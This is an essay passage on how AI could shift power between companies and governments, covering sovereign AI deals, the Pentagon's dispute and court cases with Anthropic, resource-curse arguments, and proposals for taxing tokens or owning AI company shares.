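Governments outside the United States and China worry about depending on foreigners for AI, and companies have begun to sell them "sovereign" AI, meaning data centres and models that are supposed to reduce that dependence. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these deals with the concessions that American and British oil companies held in the Middle East for much of the twentieth century. The oil companies had exclusive rights over large areas, which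 weakened the host governments' control of their own territory. Yew and colleagues think that governments buying sovereign AI could become vulnerable in a similar way, because the seller decides what sovereignty includes. They recommend measuring how much technology the buyer acquires.

They also point out where the comparison with oil fails. Oil companies had to go where the oil was, while AI companies could set up their product almost anywhere, so a government buying AI is in a weaker bargaining position. Oil states eventually took over their fields, and the oil stayed where it was. A government that seized a data centre would get the computers and perhaps a copy of the current model, but it would need its own engineers and a supply of chips to build the next one.

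### The Pentagon against Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

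On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security and shutting it out of defence work, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

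Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on civilian work. In the bargaining theory, the government had a good outside option because it could use other suppliers, and it tried to worsen Anthropic's outside option by threatening the company's other customers. Anthropic told the courts that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a university-run record of the case.

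The government found Claude hard to give up. It allowed itself up to six months to remove the model from its systems and required Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime. Lin found that the department kept negotiating after the ban, with one message reading "we are very close here", and that officials were still discussing work with a newer Anthropic model, Mythos. She ruled for the company on 27 August, holding that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused the procurement law that Hegseth had invoked.

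A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, upholding a separate designation under a broader 2018 law by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The two rulings can both stand. Before the appeals decision, the government had argued that the designations were distinct actions under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), and the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought it was retaliating against a critic, while the appeals majority thought it had excluded a supplier that would not accept an essential contract term. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court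 to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

The judges also considered whether an AI company can withhold its product after selling it. Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions existed only on paper, because the company could not enforce them technically or see how the military used Claude. The appeals majority focused on new versions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes its remark that the department cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". The department has to keep updating them, and Anthropic decides how to train each update. Under this view, a supplier has leverage over a government because the government will want the next model, even if the supplier has no secret switch in the current one.

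Supporters of the designation think no supplier should have that leverage. Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that the military cannot plan properly if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer replied in court that the government could simply buy something else. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, thought the designation would affect more than one company. Any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

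So far the dispute suggests that one supplier among several has little leverage over a rich government, though it can cause a delay. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost most of its government work. Its position would have been stronger if its rivals had also refused. Some employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did retired military officers and several trade associations. Castile's cities lost influence when the king began asking them for taxes one at a time, and AI companies that compete for the same contracts are in a similar position.

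The company also depended on independent courts. A ruler who controlled his judges could have used an equivalent of the Defense Production Act to take the model. The dispute therefore supports the idea that AI companies can gain leverage over a state, but a government may be able to remove that leverage by force as long as its soldiers and officials are willing to help.

### Doubts about the resource curse

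Critics of the intelligence curse argue that its opening comparison of Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo shows little about the effects of resources, because the two resource-rich countries differ in so many other ways. Defenders reply by citing scholarship on how revenue shapes states. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued that governments living on the same export come to resemble one another, unless they had built strong institutions before the export boom. The sociologist Miguel Centeno found that Peru, which earned a fortune in the nineteenth century by exporting guano (seabird droppings used as fertiliser), abolished an old tax in 1855 and never modernised its finances.

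Centeno also wrote that silver and willing bankers spared the Spanish Habsburgs from taxing their provinces more thoroughly. The Castilian record supports only part of this, because most of Philip II's debt was backed by taxes that Castilian cities collected. Karl's condition about earlier institutions also matters for AI, because the countries with the leading AI companies include the United States, which already has courts and an elected legislature, and China, where the ruling party doesn't let courts or a legislature check it. If Karl is right, the same income could have very different effects in the two countries.

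The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each country had a single autocratic ruler throughout. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they fear a revolt, so revenue alone does not decide how they treat their subjects. Defenders of the intelligence curse argument accept this but think AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would make rulers less afraid of revolt.

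Other critics accept the comparison but think it concerns the wrong danger. An AI system able to do every job could also design weapons or escape human control, and either might happen long before governments lost interest in their citizens. A coup or a propaganda campaign could succeed in weeks, whereas economic pressure works slowly. Defenders reply that these dangers are connected, because a coup is easier when the people who might resist it no longer do work that anyone needs. They are probably right, but their argument then depends more on AI replacing soldiers and officials than on its effect on tax revenue.

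### Taxing tokens and owning shares

Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI before those governments lose any reason to look after their citizens. They propose a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. At a rate of 10 percent, a company would owe ten cents on each dollar of tokens it sold. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, so that businesses using AI to make other things would not pay it at every stage. Each country would tax the AI used within its borders, which would give poorer countries some revenue from models that run abroad.

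Companies could understate how many tokens they sold, so Irwin and colleagues propose that large data centre operators check the counts. An operator would first compare the reported count with independent estimates made from the model's output. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the model itself. This would give a few data centre companies a role like that of the Castilian cities, which collected the king's taxes and used that position to bargain. Irwin and colleagues also acknowledge that AI superpowers might block the tax and that people can run some models on their own computers.

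The tax would raise little at first. A 10 percent tax on all of OpenAI's sales would bring in $5 billion, less than a tenth of one percent of federal receipts. The tax would keep the government partly dependent on people with money to spend on AI, but it would not restore the leverage of workers whom AI had replaced. A legislature could protect its own leverage by approving the tax for only a few years at a time, as the English Parliament did with William III's customs duties.

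*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models a combination of a tax on robots, a tax on digital services and incentives to keep data centres in Britain. Together these raise at most about 5.2 percent of output for the British government, roughly a seventh of what Britain now collects in taxes. The money goes into a public fund that grows to more than three times the country's yearly output. In the simulation, the three measures work best together because the taxes capture different kinds of income and domestic data centres enlarge the tax base.

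Governments could also own part of the AI companies. At Anthropic's valuation in November, a 10 percent stake would be worth $150 billion, and the whole company would be worth 28 percent of one year's US federal receipts. Like Henry VIII's monastery lands, a stake can be sold only once. If the government keeps the stake, its value depends on dividends that may not arrive for years. Norway invests its oil income in a fund worth about $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each resident, but it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil.

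Public ownership would give the state some of the profits, which would also be independent revenue for whoever controlled them. If a president could spend the dividends or direct the company through the government's votes, he would need fewer people's consent than he does now. A fund that paid equal sums to every citizen, under a law that only the legislature could change, would leave him less to spend on allies. But citizens would still depend on that law, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing people from gradually losing their influence.
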